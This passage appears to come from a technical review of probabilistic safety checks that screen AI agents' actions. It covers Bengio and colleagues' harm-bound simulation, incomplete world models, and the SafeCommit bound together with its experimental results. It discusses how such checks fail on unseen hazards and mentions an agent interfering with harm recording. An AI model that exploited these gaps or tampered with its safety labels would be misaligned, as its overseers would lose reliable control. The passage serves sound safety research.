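Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes of a simulated game in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of ten options and dies if its reward is too high. When α was close to zero, the check rejected almost everything, so there were few deaths and little reward. Deaths became frequent as α approached one, because the check rejected very little. At intermediate values, it performed much like a check based on the average prediction. Even a check based on the true theory allowed many deaths when the limit was a harm probability of up to 10% per choice. At 10% per choice, the chance of at least one death in 25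 choices is 93%.

The bound can also cover faults in the safety labels. One theory may predict when harm occurs and another when the system records harm. The two fit the data equally well while the recording works. A small enough α keeps both, so a check can refuse an action that would interfere with the recording if the first theory predicts that the interference is harmful.

### Whether the set can be complete

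The most obvious objection is that the set of theories may not include the true one. If it doesn't, and the observations are independent, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth on the observed data. Like the predictors in an ensemble, these theories may all make the same wrong prediction about an action missing from the data.

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, argues that no world model can anticipate every new situation in an open environment. In his example, a delivery robot trained in a warehouse's main corridor discovers a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts, which were absent from the training data, drive through it. Delgrange proposes that the verifier mark rarely visited routes as uncertified, and that the robot keep updating its model and guarantees as it collects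 data. An engineer with a fixed log can mark routes this way but has no new data for updates. Marking rarely visited routes also wouldn't help if forklifts started using the main corridor. The paper sets out a research agenda and doesn't test the proposal.

Dalrymple and colleagues address incompleteness by requiring the model to include all relevant effects and, where feasible, to allow for more outcomes than can really occur. In the warehouse, the model could allow for a forklift on any route at any time. This protects against traffic missing from the log, but it causes longer waits and more refusals. It doesn't protect against hazards the model can't represent, such as a chemical spill in a model that describes only positions and speeds.

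Another reply is to state the chance of incompleteness separately. Akewar and Ranjan (2026), in *SafeCommit*, do this for software agents that act on stored information, which may be out of date or false. Their method lists possible states of the world, uses conformal calibration to discard implausible ones, and permits an action only if it is safe in all the rest. Let β now be the probability that the true world is missing from the original list, and α the probability that calibration discards it if it is there. Then

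Pr(unsafe action) ≤ β + (1 − β)α ≤ α + β.

With α = 5% and β = 10%, the limit is 14.5%. Calibration can reduce α but not β. To estimate β, engineers need cases where they know the true state of the world, and those cases must resemble future ones.

If the remaining worlds disagree about an action, the agent first tries a check with few side effects, such as reading a file's permissions. In the deletion example, it could check whether a backup exists, if somebody had put "the backup is off" on the list. Akewar and Ranjan tested this in a simulator with α = 5%. An agent that acted on the single most plausible world took an unsafe action in 41.2% of episodes, compared with 2.6% for the full method. Without the checks, the unsafe rate was 2.5%, but the agent declined to act in 52.8% of episodes. With them, it always found an action, using an average of 0.55 checks per episode. The experiment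 always included the true world on the list, so β was zero by design and the results don't show how large it would be in practice.
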